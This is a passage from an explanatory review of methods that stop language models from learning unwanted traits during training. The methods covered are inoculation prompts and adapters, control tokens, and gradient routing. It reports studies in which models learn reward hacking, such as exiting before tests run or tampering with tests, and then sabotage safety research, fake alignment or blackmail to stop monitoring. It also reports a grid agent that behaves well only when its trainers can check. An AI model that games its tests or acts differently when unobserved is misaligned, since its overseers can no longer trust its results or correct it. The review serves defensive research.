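| Abusive replies to Reddit posts | Qwen 2 7B base | 0.69 |
| Reward hacking | Mixtral Instruct | 0.57 |
| Agreeing with wrong answers in arithmetic | Gemma 2B Instruct | 0.57 |

Prompts that elicit more of the trait tend to protect better, as the explaining-away account implies. For instance, a request for "a very mean and disrespectful response" reduced abuse more than a request for "a harassing response".

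The exceptions show how exact the prompt has to be. On the arithmetic data, "Behave as if the above solution is correct." protected far better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". Prompting the model to praise the user during training made it praise users less afterwards, but it still agreed with their mistakes. Praise and agreement always occurred together in the training data, but the prompt covered only praise.

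A prompt can also keep the model from learning a wanted trait. In a small test, the team trained GPT-4.1 mini on answers that were both playful and brief, with a prompt that asked for brevity. The model learned almost all of the playfulness and almost none of the brevity. But when they trained it on empathetic and playful answers with a prompt that asked for playfulness, the model also failed to learn empathy, because playful answers tend to be empathetic anyway. A good prompt therefore has to elicit the unwanted trait strongly and the wanted one as little as possible.

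The reward-hacking experiment on the Qwen base model fits the account less well. None of the prompts made the untrained model cheat, yet they protected it. Prompting Mixtral with an example of a cheating solution also elicited no cheating, but the example was still among the better prompts. These prompts may have made cheating more probable, but not enough for it to appear in the model's answers. Or the model may have learned early in training to connect the prompt with cheating. The trait would then be in the weights but tied to the prompt, and it would matter little how weakly the prompt elicited cheating at the start.

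Preliminary experiments by Wichers's team suggest that protection can weaken over a longer training run, as training overrides the model's original understanding of the prompt. Using the prompt on data without the unwanted behaviour did not significantly reduce performance on the tasks themselves, but it made the model trained on Reddit replies worse at following instructions.

### Prompts in reinforcement learning

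The experiments so far trained the model to imitate fixed answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, so a prompt affects both which answers it produces and how it learns from them.

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tried inoculation in this setting in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). Their models learned to cheat on coding tasks and then became misaligned in other ways, such as sabotaging safety research or pretending to be aligned. According to Riché and colleagues, inoculation prompting reduced this wider misalignment by 75 to 90%. The models still cheated, but because the prompt presented reward hacking as acceptable, they were less likely to learn the broader lesson that an assistant that cheats is a bad assistant.

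Anthropic has since used the method on models it released. Africa and Holmes, citing the company's risk reports, say that Anthropic used it in high-risk parts of the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect outside Anthropic. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so an honest solution would fail. The system prompt hinted that the model could cheat by ending the program before the tests ran or by returning the expected values directly. Across five training runs, the models that learned to hack did so almost every time by the end. They also became more willing to blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system, or to frame a human colleague. In another set of runs, they added "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case" to the prompt.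 Those models also hacked, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that had never learned to hack.

The researchers then tried to teach the same idea in advance by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that describe reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws in tests. The model came to approve of reward hacking and defended that opinion in debate. But after it learned to hack, it was more misaligned than unprotected models, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 in individual runs compared with 0.25 to 0.36. So the model's stated approval of hacking was not enough to prevent misalignment. The documents had also made it somewhat misaligned on one test before the coding runs began, and they may have strengthened the link between hacking and misalignment they were meant to break.

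Results in reinforcement learning vary. Jose and Stastny cite a replication by Golechha and colleagues that found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting, and Africa and Holmes cite work by Wong and colleagues in which it only partly protected against reward hacking itself. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models that could pass arithmetic puzzles by tampering with the test did so nearly 100% of the time with an inoculation prompt and almost never after the researchers removed it. *Countdown-Code* interprets this as cheating that depends on the prompt. The models had clearly learned to cheat, so the result fits the view that inoculation ties a trait to a cue better than the view that it stops the model from learning the trait.

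The prompt may also steer the model towards bad strategies, and Jose and Stastny warn that inoculation can speed up reward hacking in this way. Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model tries. If a model cheats once in 10,000 attempts, a short training run may never reward cheating. If the prompt raises the rate to one in two, training rewards cheating from the first step.

Ariana Azarbal and colleagues proposed a remedy in October 2025, which they call recontextualization. It uses one prompt to generate an answer and another to train on it. For a coding task, the developer might proceed as follows:

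1. Ask the model for a general solution and tell it not to exploit the tests.
2. Score the answer it writes.
3. Replace the instruction with one that permits exploiting the tests, and update the weights as if the model had written the answer under that instruction.

The first prompt tells the model not to cheat, which keeps cheating rare. If the model cheats anyway, the second prompt makes the cheating look like obedience. Without the swap, the model would be rewarded for cheating after being told not to, which might teach it to ignore instructions. Riché and colleagues report that the contrast between the two prompts strengthens the inoculation effect. The drawback is that the model trains on answers it might not have written under the second prompt, whereas standard reinforcement learning assumes the same prompt is used in both steps.

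### From prompts to adapters

A prompt can only bring out a trait that the model is able and willing to show when asked. Developers can get around this limit by training the trait into a detachable set of weights. Zhou, Lu and colleagues did this in *Making Harmful Behaviors Unlearnable for Large Language Models* (2023), two years before the work on inoculation prompting. They called the weights "security vectors", but these were LoRA adapters, not steering vectors.

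The team trained an adapter on 100 very harmful question-and-answer pairs until Llama 2 7B Chat gave harmful answers with the adapter attached. During this training, they alternated several steps of updating the adapter with one step of updating the model, so that the adapter would keep working as the model's weights changed. Then they froze the adapter, fine-tuned the model on other data, and switched the adapter off.

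After ordinary fine-tuning on 1,000 harmful examples, 55% of the model's answers received the worst possible harmfulness rating. With the adapter attached during training, none did. The model could still learn other things from the same training run. When the harmful examples were mixed with 100 invented personal profiles, the model reproduced every profile perfectly and still gave no answers with the worst rating. In another run, training examples identified the model as "AOA", an absolutely obedient agent. It adopted the name but still refused to help with shoplifting.

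The protection weakened when the team fine-tuned the model at five times the learning rate used for the adapter. Training a new adapter at the higher rate restored the protection. So an adapter can stop matching the model if the model's weights move too far.

Riché's team developed this approach into inoculation adapters, which they use in three stages.

1. **Train the trait alone.** The developer trains a LoRA adapter on examples that show the unwanted trait and not the wanted one.
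2. **Train the task.** The developer freezes this adapter, attaches it to the model, and adds a second adapter. Only the second one changes as the model trains on data that contain both traits.
3. **Discard the first adapter.** The developer keeps the model and the second adapter.

In one experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on reckless advice about extreme sports, translated into French. They wanted it to learn to answer in French without becoming misaligned. They made the first adapter from 5,000 ordinary conversations about other subjects, which another model had rewritten to be grossly misaligned. Across six experiments, adapters made from the task's own questions suppressed the trait no better on average, so the two sets of data did not need to match.

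### Two adapters with gates

The basic adapter acts at full strength on every token. This can suppress the wanted trait along with the unwanted one, so Riché's team designed two variants that learn when to reduce the adapter's strength.

A LoRA adapter contains two matrices. The first, A, reduces an activation x to a short list of r numbers (32 in these experiments), and the second, B, expands the list back to full size. The adapter's contribution is B(Ax). The gated inoculation adapter changes this to

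Δ(x) = B(g(x) ⊙ Ax), with g(x) = σ(Wx + b).

Here ⊙ multiplies two lists element by element, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The gate g(x) is a list of r scaling factors, which the model sets separately for each token. Training adjusts W and b but leaves A and B frozen. Every factor starts at 0.5, and W and b learn at 30 times the rate of the task adapter so that the gate can settle before the task adapter has learned much.

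The complementary-gated adapter also controls the task adapter, in the opposite direction:

Δ(x) = B₁(g(x) ⊙ A₁x) + B₂((1 − g(x)) ⊙ A₂x),

where A₁ and B₁ belong to the inoculation adapter, and A₂ and B₂ to the task adapter. If a control is at 0.9, the inoculation adapter contributes 90% of its usual amount through that channel and the task adapter contributes 10%. The gradient for the task adapter shrinks by the same factor. Where the inoculation adapter accounts for a token well, the task adapter has both less error to correct and less opportunity to correct it. This is close to the idea of gradient routing, except that the model learns the division instead of taking it from labels.

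After training, the developer removes the gates too, and the task adapter acts at full strength everywhere. Both variants keep more of the wanted trait than the basic adapter does, but they suppress the unwanted trait less and leave more cues that can bring it back.

### Traits that a prompt cannot elicit

Riché's team compared the methods on three traits that prompts failed to draw out. The clearest case is a cipher that the model did not know. It shifts each letter of a word forward in the alphabet by an amount that depends on the letter's position: 7 places for the first letter, 8 for the second, 9 for the third, and so on. The French word "chat" becomes "jpjd". In general, a letter at position i, counting from 0, moves forward by

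kᵢ = (7 + i) mod 21

places, and starts again at A after Z.

The task data contained 50,000 French answers, all written in this cipher, so the model never saw a readable French word during this training. The researchers wanted Llama-3.1-70B to learn to answer in French without learning the cipher. Stating the cipher's rule in a prompt could not make the model apply it, so the prompt accounted for almost nothing in the data.

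The model learned the cipher slowly under ordinary training. The quality of its decoded French was close to 0 after 5,000 examples, about 0.05 after 15,000 and above 0.20 after 50,000. Inoculation prompting did not prevent the model from learning the cipher. With any of the three kinds of inoculation adapter, the model learned to answer in plain French and did not reliably learn the cipher. The adapter, trained on about 48,000 other enciphered answers, already supplied the encoding, so the preference for French was the main thing left to learn.

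This experiment extends the method beyond dispositions, because the adapter supplied a new ability and kept the finished model from acquiring it. Beckmann and Butlin's account of persona vectors applies to abilities that a model already has and that a vector makes accessible.

The second trait was hate speech, which Qwen2.5-7B refused to produce on request. The adapters suppressed this trait, but the prompt did not. The third was sycophancy in a Gemma base model, which followed prompts unreliably. The researchers wanted the inoculation adapter to learn flattery but not instruction following, so they first trained a temporary instruction-following adapter and left it attached while they trained the inoculation adapter. Only the three kinds of inoculation adapter suppressed the sycophancy, and they did so only partly.

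Preventative steering succeeded with the cipher and the hate speech, which is surprising because its vectors also came from prompts. To get those vectors, the researchers had to relax their usual filter and keep the pairs of answers that differed most in the trait, even where both were weak. They also multiplied a vector by five, which a developer cannot do to a sentence in a prompt. This may be why steering worked even though the tendency was too faint for a prompt to bring out.

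Riché's team suggests two reasons why adapters work well. First, they elicit a trait more strongly than a prompt does, which is the explaining-away account again. Second, anything the task adapter does learn about the trait may depend on the inoculation adapter and stop working when that adapter is removed. Some of the trait would then remain in the finished model, but in an inactive form.

Their control experiments suggest that the content of the adapter matters most. A frozen adapter with random weights of the same overall size gave no protection. An adapter trained on an unrelated trait gave some, but much less than one trained on the unwanted trait, and it also weakened the wanted trait. The unrelated adapter could not have accounted for the unwanted trait in the data, so the researchers suspect that the model had partly learned to associate the wanted and unwanted traits with the adapter's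 presence.

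## Learning the trait behind a control token

Conditional training lets a model learn unwanted behaviour in full and ties it to a control token. This is attractive because a model can still learn a lot from flawed text, and one that has never seen bad text may be poor at recognising it.

### Scoring, labelling and training

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) used the method during pretraining, the first stage of a model's training. The procedure has five steps.

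1. Split each document into short segments, which are sentences in prose and lines in code.
2. Score each segment with a reward model, an automatic judge of how acceptable the text is.
3. Compare the score with a fixed threshold. Put a good token before the segment if it reaches the threshold and a bad token if it does not.
4. Train on the labelled text with the usual loss.
5. To generate text, start with the good token and set the probability of the bad token to zero.

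The model also learns to predict the labels, because they are part of the training text. Without the block in step 5, it might produce a bad token partway through an answer and continue in that style.

A formula from Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, helps to explain why a label makes a difference. An ordinary model's prediction is

p(next token | context) = Σ_f p(next token | context, f) × p(f | context),

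where f is the kind of text and the sum runs over all kinds. The model has to work out f from the context, so whoever writes the context can influence it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an insult has a probability of 0.2 in toxic text and 0.0001 in other text. After a polite passage, the model might put the chance of toxic text at 1%, which gives the insult a probability of about 0.002. After a rude passage it might put that chance at 90%, and the insult's probability rises to 0.18. A good token replaces this guess with a fixed answer, so the probability stays at 0.0001 in both cases. A real model can fall short of this ideal, because it may give the token too little weight.

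### Toxicity, personal information and code style

Korbak's team tested the method on three tasks, using models with 124 million weights and 3.3 billion tokens of training text per task. For toxicity, a classifier estimated how likely each sentence was to be rude or abusive. For personal information, a detector counted names, email addresses, phone numbers and similar details. For code, a style checker counted departures from PEP8, the standard style guide for Python. The threshold was zero in the last two tasks, so a single personal detail or PEP8 departure made a segment bad.

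Conditional training reduced unwanted content by up to an order of magnitude. Across 4,096 samples, the average toxicity score was 0.0141 after ordinary training and 0.0011 after conditional training. Conditional models lost little general ability. After fine-tuning on eight language-understanding tasks, the conditional toxicity model averaged 71.4 and the ordinary one 72.1. On a test of programming problems, however, conditional training did worse than ordinary training.

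The team also tried discarding low-scoring documents. This produced cleaner code than conditional training, but it reduced general ability more in both the code and personal-information tasks.

They then had another language model write prompts designed to draw out bad text over ten rounds, building on its most successful attempts. For toxicity and personal information, the conditional model's average score stayed up to ten times lower than the ordinary model's, but the conditional model's score kept rising, with no clear plateau by the tenth round. Its worst single prompt for personal information, a list of five similar email addresses, led to a score of 0.058, higher than the 0.036 from the worst prompt found for the ordinary model. The conditional model could evidently still write email addresses despite the good token if the context was strong enough.

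These were very small models, but Korbak and colleagues note that PaLM 2, a larger Google model also from 2023, used control tokens on only a fraction of its pretraining data and still got good results for toxicity.

### Labels from the start or only at the end

Developers usually pretrain a model on unlabelled text and correct its behaviour afterwards. To compare this with labelling from the start, Korbak's team took ordinary models partway through pretraining and added labels for the rest of the run. On personal information, where a lower score is better, the final score was 0.0013 with labels throughout, 0.0018 with labels in the second half and 0.0023 with labels in only the last tenth. The late-labelled models were also easier to attack. It took ten rounds of hostile prompts to push the fully labelled model to a score that a late-labelled model reached after one.

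A model that has read billions of unlabelled tokens has already learned to produce personal information unconditionally, so training with late labels has to undo that habit as well as teach a new one. The experiment can't show how much this matters, because the models with late labels also saw far less labelled text. Adding the new control tokens also worsened these models' behaviour and ability for about the first 100 million tokens that followed.

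In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They inserted a warning tag at random positions in each harmful passage, amounting to 5% of the passage's length, and left safe text untagged.

Their model uses the tag differently when it generates text. At each step it considers several possible continuations and estimates how likely the tag is to follow each one. It discards the half that the tag is most likely to follow and chooses among the rest in the usual way. The model therefore uses what it learned about harmful text to screen its own output, without needing a label in the prompt.

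The team measured how often the models complied with harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless maths problems, which often weakens safety training. The rate was about 8% with tags in pretraining and about 30% with tags only in fine-tuning. The difference overstates the benefit of early tags, because the model with tags in pretraining had also learned from rewritten harmful text, examples of refusals and moral lessons. Those additions alone reduced the rate from 38.8% to 20.0%. The drop from 20.0% to about 8% is a better estimate of what the tags and the filtered generation added.

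One result from Maini and colleagues supports keeping unsafe text in the training data. A model trained only on the safest text complied with harmful requests 43.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for a model trained on all the data. They suggest that the first model was trained on too little unsafe text to learn how to respond to it.

### When the label is missing

Later researchers have used labels mostly to make pretraining more efficient, but their experiments also show that a model can come to depend on its labels. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of its text. A 1.6-billion-weight model trained this way throughout averaged 50.3 on ten benchmarks when tested without domains, compared with 55.7 for an ordinary model.

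They fixed this by leaving the domains out for the last 10% of training. The average then rose to 56.7, and an ordinary model needed 50% more data to match that. The domains still worked as controls after this phase. The team generated 4,096 texts after the Wikipedia domain and scored them with the toxicity classifier Korbak's team had used. These texts were several times less toxic than those generated without a domain. On a common-sense test, the model scored 60.9% after the domain of a trivia site and 53.6% after that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts.

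An unlabelled final phase would be risky if developers wanted bad behaviour to appear only in response to a label. It trains the model to imitate whatever the unlabelled text contains, so they would have to filter that text first. Korbak's team more cautiously left labels off about 1% of sentences, which slightly improved general ability and barely worsened behaviour.

Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, studied the same dependence with artificial languages. They generated sentences by applying grammar rules in five stages, with two possible sets of rules at each stage, giving 32 grammars. Labels identified the set used at none, one, three or all five stages. Half the training sentences had these labels and the other half had blanks. They then gave the models the start of a sentence without labels and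 counted how often the models completed it grammatically.

| Stages labelled in training | 5-token prompt | 10-token prompt | 25-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 83% | 82% |
| 1 | 80% | 82% | 88% |
| 3 | 7% | 88% | 88% |
| 5 | 0% | 74% | 83% |

After training with full labels, a model prompted with five tokens never produced a grammatical sentence, but with 25 tokens it did as well as the model trained without labels. The researchers explain this with a formula much like the one above. Labels make it easier to learn p(next token | context, f), but they give the model less practice at estimating p(f | context), which it needs when there is no label. A long prompt makes that estimate easy. To test this explanation, they tried to predict the grammar from the models' activations. After five tokens, their predictions were no better than chance for models trained with three or five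 labels.

All four models had the same average loss on unlabelled text, so a developer who monitored only the loss would have missed the problem. The results suggest that a model with control tokens could behave erratically without a label, especially early in a conversation.

Training can also put useful behaviour behind a label. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate documents on a five-step scale and put each rating in front of its document. They pretrained a 7.5-billion-parameter model from scratch, with ratings on only the maths and code documents. When prompted with the best rating labels, it averaged 48.7 on eight benchmarks, compared with 43.1 for an ordinary model. On a set of school maths problems, the scores were 50.2 and 35.8.

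In a related experiment that started from a partly trained model, the model trained on rated text was also tested without a label. It did about as well as a model trained on unrated text, so the extra skill appeared only with the label. Ratings helped less in fine-tuning, raising the averages on three datasets by 0.8 to 1.7 points, probably because the datasets' developers had already removed most of the poor examples.

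Detailed labels seem to make pretraining more efficient than coarse ones do. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that with web addresses and detailed quality scores, a model needed 60 billion tokens to match ordinary pretraining on 100 billion, while coarse labels made no noticeable difference. A good-or-bad token is about as coarse as a label can be, so it is probably useful for control rather than faster learning. Developers of large models have adopted detailed labels. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes an open model whose pretraining documents began with their type, language, subject and source.

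### Toxic data and the representation of toxicity

A control token can suppress toxic text only if the model can distinguish toxic text from other text. Li, Chen and colleagues found in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) that training on more toxic data can make this distinction clearer in the model's internal representations. They trained their models without labels, but the result is relevant to whether bad data is worth keeping.

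They began with a tiny transformer that had to represent 12 features in a residual stream of only four dimensions, so the features' directions had to overlap. They defined the entanglement of feature i as

E_i = max |v_i · v_j| over all other features j,

where each v is a direction of length 1. An entanglement of 0 means that a developer can change one feature without affecting the others. At 0.8, pushing the activation one unit along v_i also moves it 0.8 units along some other feature's direction, or against it. When a feature was rare in the training data, its entanglement was high. Adding more examples of it brought its entanglement down to about the average for the other features.

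The team then pretrained one-billion-weight models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, which made up 0% to 25% of the total. They trained linear classifiers to detect toxicity from the output of each attention head. The classifiers were more accurate on average for the 25% model than for the model with no 4chan posts, and more of them were highly accurate. This suggests that the 25% model had a clearer linear representation of toxicity, although the team measured entanglement only in the tiny transformer.

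Without steering, the model with 10% toxic data produced more toxic text than the clean one (49.5 against 41.4 on a 100-point scale), but it was easier to correct. Subtracting a toxicity direction from 30 attention heads during generation, at a weak setting, reduced its score to 16.3 and the clean model's to 36.3, with almost the same loss on ordinary text. The advantage was less consistent with stronger steering. At settings that raised both models' losses by a similar amount, the model with toxic data was much less toxic on one set of prompts (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on another (14.3 against 13.3). The benefit also shrank when toxic posts exceeded 10% of the data.

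Li and colleagues compared this with two earlier methods that label each training text with its toxicity and ask for non-toxic text when the model is used. The models trained this way scored 22.0 and 19.0 on the first set of prompts, which is better than the clean model with weak steering but worse than the model with 10% toxic data. Labels and steering both rely on what the model has learned from toxic text.

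### Control tokens and inoculation prompts

Developers put a bad token or an inoculation prompt before unwanted text in training, then leave it out when the model is in use. Beyond that, the two methods have different requirements.

| | Conditional training | Inoculation prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Before bad training text | A bad token | A request for the trait |
| Before good training text | A good token | Nothing, or the same request |
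| When the model is in use | The good token | Nothing |
| Source of the label's meaning | The contrast between good and bad text | What the model already associates with the words |

A new control token means nothing to the model at first, so it can't make bad text less surprising, and early in training the model learns from that text as much as it would without the token. Conditional training needs both good and bad text because the model connects the behaviour with the bad token only by also seeing good text with a different token. If every segment had the bad token, nothing in training would stop the behaviour from spreading to text without it, as in the cue version of the toy example before the clean examples appear.

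An inoculation prompt can work even when every training example shows the trait, because the model has already learned what the prompt's words mean. Gao's team replaced each web domain with a random string, which has no prior meaning, and got the same benchmark average as with real domains. With enough varied data, a model can learn what a label means just from the texts that follow it.

Conditional training requires a score for every segment. If the scorer labels a bad segment as good, the model learns to produce such text after the good token. With inoculation prompting, the developer can instead put the same sentence before every example, but has to know which trait to describe.

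The two methods also have different aims for the finished model. With inoculation, developers hope the model won't show the trait when no label is present, and they count it as a failure if some cue brings the trait back. In conditional training, the model can lower its loss on bad segments only by becoming good at writing them, so the weights keep the behaviour and the token controls whether it appears. A company that runs the model on its own servers can add the good token to every request and block the bad one. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can use the bad token.

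### A label that users cannot write

The user's text shares an input with the good token and can counteract it, as the list of email addresses did. Castillo and colleagues tried to prevent this by giving the labels a separate input. They also replaced the two tokens with 844 labels for the content and style of a passage. To make these, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activations down into thousands of features, and grouped features with similar meanings.

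During pretraining, one part of the three-billion-parameter model reads a list of features that the next passage contains or lacks. A second part, which writes the text, can read the first part's output but cannot change it, so nothing a user types can overwrite the list. If nobody sets the features, the model predicts them from the text so far.

The team steered the model towards 50 concepts and had another language model search for wording that would remove each concept from its answers. Steering kept 92% of its effect. It kept 26% and 19% in two other open models steered with ordinary prompts. A closer comparison is a model of similar size that the team had fine-tuned to follow such prompts, where steering kept 85%. The gap between these last two models, the new one and the fine-tuned one, was larger against an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, which overcame the steering for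 2 of 37 concepts in the new model and 21 of 47 in the fine-tuned one.

The experiment used general concepts rather than bad behaviours, so it did not test whether the design can hold back malice or toxicity. Castillo and colleagues also reused a small dataset almost ten times, and they estimate that labelling enough text to avoid the repetition would take about half as much computing as pretraining. The separate input does not protect against someone with access to the model's internals, either. When the team added vectors directly to the residual stream, the steering weakened about as much as it did with other methods.

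## Learning the trait in a part that can be deleted

A model trained with control tokens still has the unwanted behaviour in its weights. Gradient routing is meant to confine that behaviour to a part of the network that developers delete before release. If the behaviour was only in that part, no prompt can bring it back. Gradient routing experiments are the strongest evidence that a model can learn a trait in a removable part, because deleting the part directly tests whether the behaviour was there.

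### Masking the backward pass

A network makes a prediction in a forward pass, from its first layer to its last. Training then runs a backward pass, which starts at the loss and works back through the layers to find how each value contributed to the error. The gradient at a value v is a sum over the later values u that v feeds into. Cloud and colleagues multiply each term of that sum by a number α, which the developer chooses for each training example:

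D(v) = Σ_u α_vu × D(u) × ∂u/∂v.

Here D(v) is the masked gradient of the loss at v, and D is 1 at the loss. If every α is 1, this is ordinary training. Where α is 0, no gradient passes back along that connection, so the example doesn't update earlier weights through it.

In PyTorch, a widely used programming library for neural networks, the mask takes one line per layer:

`x = mask * act + (1 - mask) * act.detach()`

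`act` is the layer's activation, and `detach()` returns the same numbers but blocks the gradient. If an activation is 3 and its mask is 0, the line gives 0 × 3 + 1 × 3 = 3, the same as with a mask of 1. The mask therefore leaves the forward pass unchanged and affects only which parts of the network learn from each prediction.

For language models, Cloud's team used this in a procedure called expand, route, ablate.

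1. **Expand.** Add new neurons with random weights to some of the layers.
2. **Route.** Train the model from scratch. On unwanted text, lower the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers to zero or even below it, so that mainly the new neurons learn.
3. **Ablate.** Delete the new neurons, then train the model very briefly on good text to repair the damage.

### Absorption

In the toy example, routing did better than filtering when a label was missing, partly because of absorption. Cloud et al. explain in three steps how absorption could work in a real network.

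1. Training on the labelled examples creates features in the new region that are useful for a broader task than those examples.
2. The region takes part in every forward pass, so these features also help to predict related examples that nobody labelled.
3. This leaves less error on those examples, so gradient descent does less to build the same features elsewhere.

In one experiment, the team pretrained a model with 303 million weights. They let gradients pass through only one entry of the residual stream in the middle layers when the next token was "California". After training, the tokens most closely associated with that entry included Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Sacramento, although the team had not routed any of them. Adding a number to the entry made the model write about California.

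The team then tested removal on a model with 28 million weights, trained on simple children's stories. Stories that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland made up 20% of the data, and the team wanted a model that predicted these badly and all the others well. They labelled varying shares of the forest stories and treated the rest as ordinary. When all the forest stories were labelled, the filtered model remained the worst at predicting them after retraining on 64 of them. When only some were labelled, routing made the model worse at predicting forest stories than filtering did, both before and after retraining. But routing also made the model worse at predicting other stories, and more so as more text was routed.

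The same test included DEMix, a method that uses a separate module that runs only on the labelled stories. When some forest stories were unlabelled, deleting this module did not remove the forest knowledge. The module had not run on the unlabelled forest stories, so the rest of the network had to learn them in full. This fits the second step of the explanation.

The virology test used a larger model, with 700 million weights, and much narrower labels. The researchers routed 20 tokens, such as "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons damaged the whole model, and the loss rose slightly more on general web text than on virology. The researchers repaired the model with 32 steps of training on general text, then tried to restore the lost knowledge by retraining on two virology examples. At the best point in this retraining, the loss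 on virology was still 0.182 above its original level, compared with 0.032 on general text. Excluding the 20 routed tokens lowered the virology figure only to 0.171, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those words. Retraining on two examples is a weak attack, and later experiments used far stronger ones.

### An agent with two goals

Cloud and colleagues studied something closer to a disposition than knowledge of forests or viruses is, using a small agent that moves around a five-by-five grid containing a diamond and a ghost. The trainers wanted the agent to go to the diamond and avoid the ghost, but they could check which one it had reached in only some episodes. The agent could also tell in advance which squares they could check.

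Ordinary reward training taught the agent to exploit this by avoiding the ghost when the trainers could check and going to a nearby ghost when they could not. Training only on the checked episodes did not produce a competent agent.

For routing, the agent had one module for each goal and a gate that mixed their outputs. When the trainers saw the agent reach the ghost, they updated only the ghost module and trained the gate to rely on that module. They did the same with the diamond module when they saw the agent reach the diamond. In unchecked episodes, the whole network learned as usual. After training, they switched off the ghost module, and the agent headed for the diamond even when neither goal's square could be checked. With checks possible on 5% of squares, routing did about as well as the other methods did with checks possible on 30%.

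Most of the agent's tendency to seek the ghost, including what it learned in unchecked episodes, was therefore in a part of the network that could be deleted. But the trainers had built the network so that the diamond module could control the agent on its own. Cloud and colleagues warn that models do not generally behave coherently after such a deletion.

### Masking weights instead of activations

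The mask's placement caused some of the damage in the language-model tests. Suppose part of a layer computes W₂f(W₁x), where W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices and f is a simple function. Blocking the gradient at the activation f(W₁x) prevents W₁ from learning, but it also stops the gradient from reaching earlier layers through W₁. W₂ comes after the block, so it still learns from the unwanted text.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) solves both problems with selective gradient masking. The method computes every gradient as usual, then sets the gradients of the protected weights to zero just before the update. This protects both W₁ and W₂ and still lets corrections reach earlier layers.

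| Training text | Forward pass | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | Whole network | Only the dedicated part |
| Labelled as wanted | Dedicated part switched off | Everything else |
| Unlabelled | Whole network | All weights |

Switching off the dedicated part for some of the wanted text prepares the model for the deletion.

The team trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. They dedicated one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer to biology. For comparison, they trained one model without the articles that Wikipedia's classifier labelled as biology, and another that also lacked articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The classifier labelled whole articles, so biology inside an article on another subject was not labelled as biology.

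The table shows how much less computing an ordinary model would have needed to predict each kind of text equally well. A high figure means successful removal for biology but damage for other kinds of text. The last column gives the number of biology tokens needed to retrain each model to an ordinary model's level.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | General topics | Tokens to relearn biology |
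|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | about 6% | 92 million |

The filtered models have negative figures for general topics because they used the computing saved by filtering to train on more general text. Routing removed the most biology knowledge and did less damage to neighbouring subjects than the strict filter, but on general topics it lost the equivalent of about 6% of the computing.

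One conventional unlearning method scrambles a finished model's internal representations of a topic. A model treated this way relearned biology from only 13 million tokens, so the method had evidently hidden most of the knowledge instead of removing it. The routed model took as long to relearn biology as a model that had never seen the biology articles, which the removable-place view predicts. Its slightly weaker general ability may partly explain this. When the team compared it with weakly filtered models of equal general ability, the difference disappeared late in the retraining.

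Much of the biology missing from the routed model after the deletion was never learned. Even before the deletion, the model knew only as much biology as an ordinary model trained with 85% less compute, because such a small dedicated part learned the subject poorly. A model trained with looser masking knew much more biology before the deletion and still lost most of it afterwards, which is better evidence that the knowledge was in the deleted part.

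### How much leaks out

To measure how much unlabelled material reaches the rest of the network, Shilov's team trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. They defined

leakage = (Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much) / (unlabelled Spanish tokens in training).

In one run, 144 million Spanish tokens had no label. After the deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. Leakage, the second number divided by the first, was therefore about 0.007. Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because every token the filter misses has its full effect. Leakage fell steadily as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, but these models are tiny, so the trend may not continue in larger ones.

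To look for absorption directly, the researchers also removed all the masks from a trained model and measured how strongly text in each language would change each group of weights. Spanish text would mainly change the dedicated weights, as expected if absorption occurs. But the remaining weights would receive updates of similar size from both languages, which is hard to reconcile with such low leakage. The researchers suspect that an update's direction matters as well as its size.

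### Modules for dual-use knowledge

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave each sensitive subject its own removable module. Their purpose was to let a company offer, for example, virology knowledge to a vetted laboratory and withhold it from everyone else. In their gradient-routed auxiliary modules, each layer's main component computes

h_out = Σ_i m_i E_i(h_in),

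where E₁ is a large shared module, the other E's are small modules for single subjects, and each m is 1 or 0 depending on whether that module is switched on.

They trained models with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of general text, plus about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Text on a subject always trained that subject's module, but trained the shared weights only half the time. With a module switched off, the model predicted text on that subject about as badly as a model trained without it. One training run produced all five combinations of subjects, whereas filtering the data took five runs. As a module's contribution was turned up from 0 to 1, performance on its subject rose gradually to its full level and general performance stayed the same, which is unusually direct evidence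 that the module held the knowledge.

LoRA adapters worked as well as the routed modules when every text had a correct label. For this comparison, the researchers trained a model on general text alone, froze it, and then trained an adapter for each subject. The routed modules combined better, though. Virology performance stayed the same with all four modules switched on, whereas adding several adapters together worsened performance on every subject.

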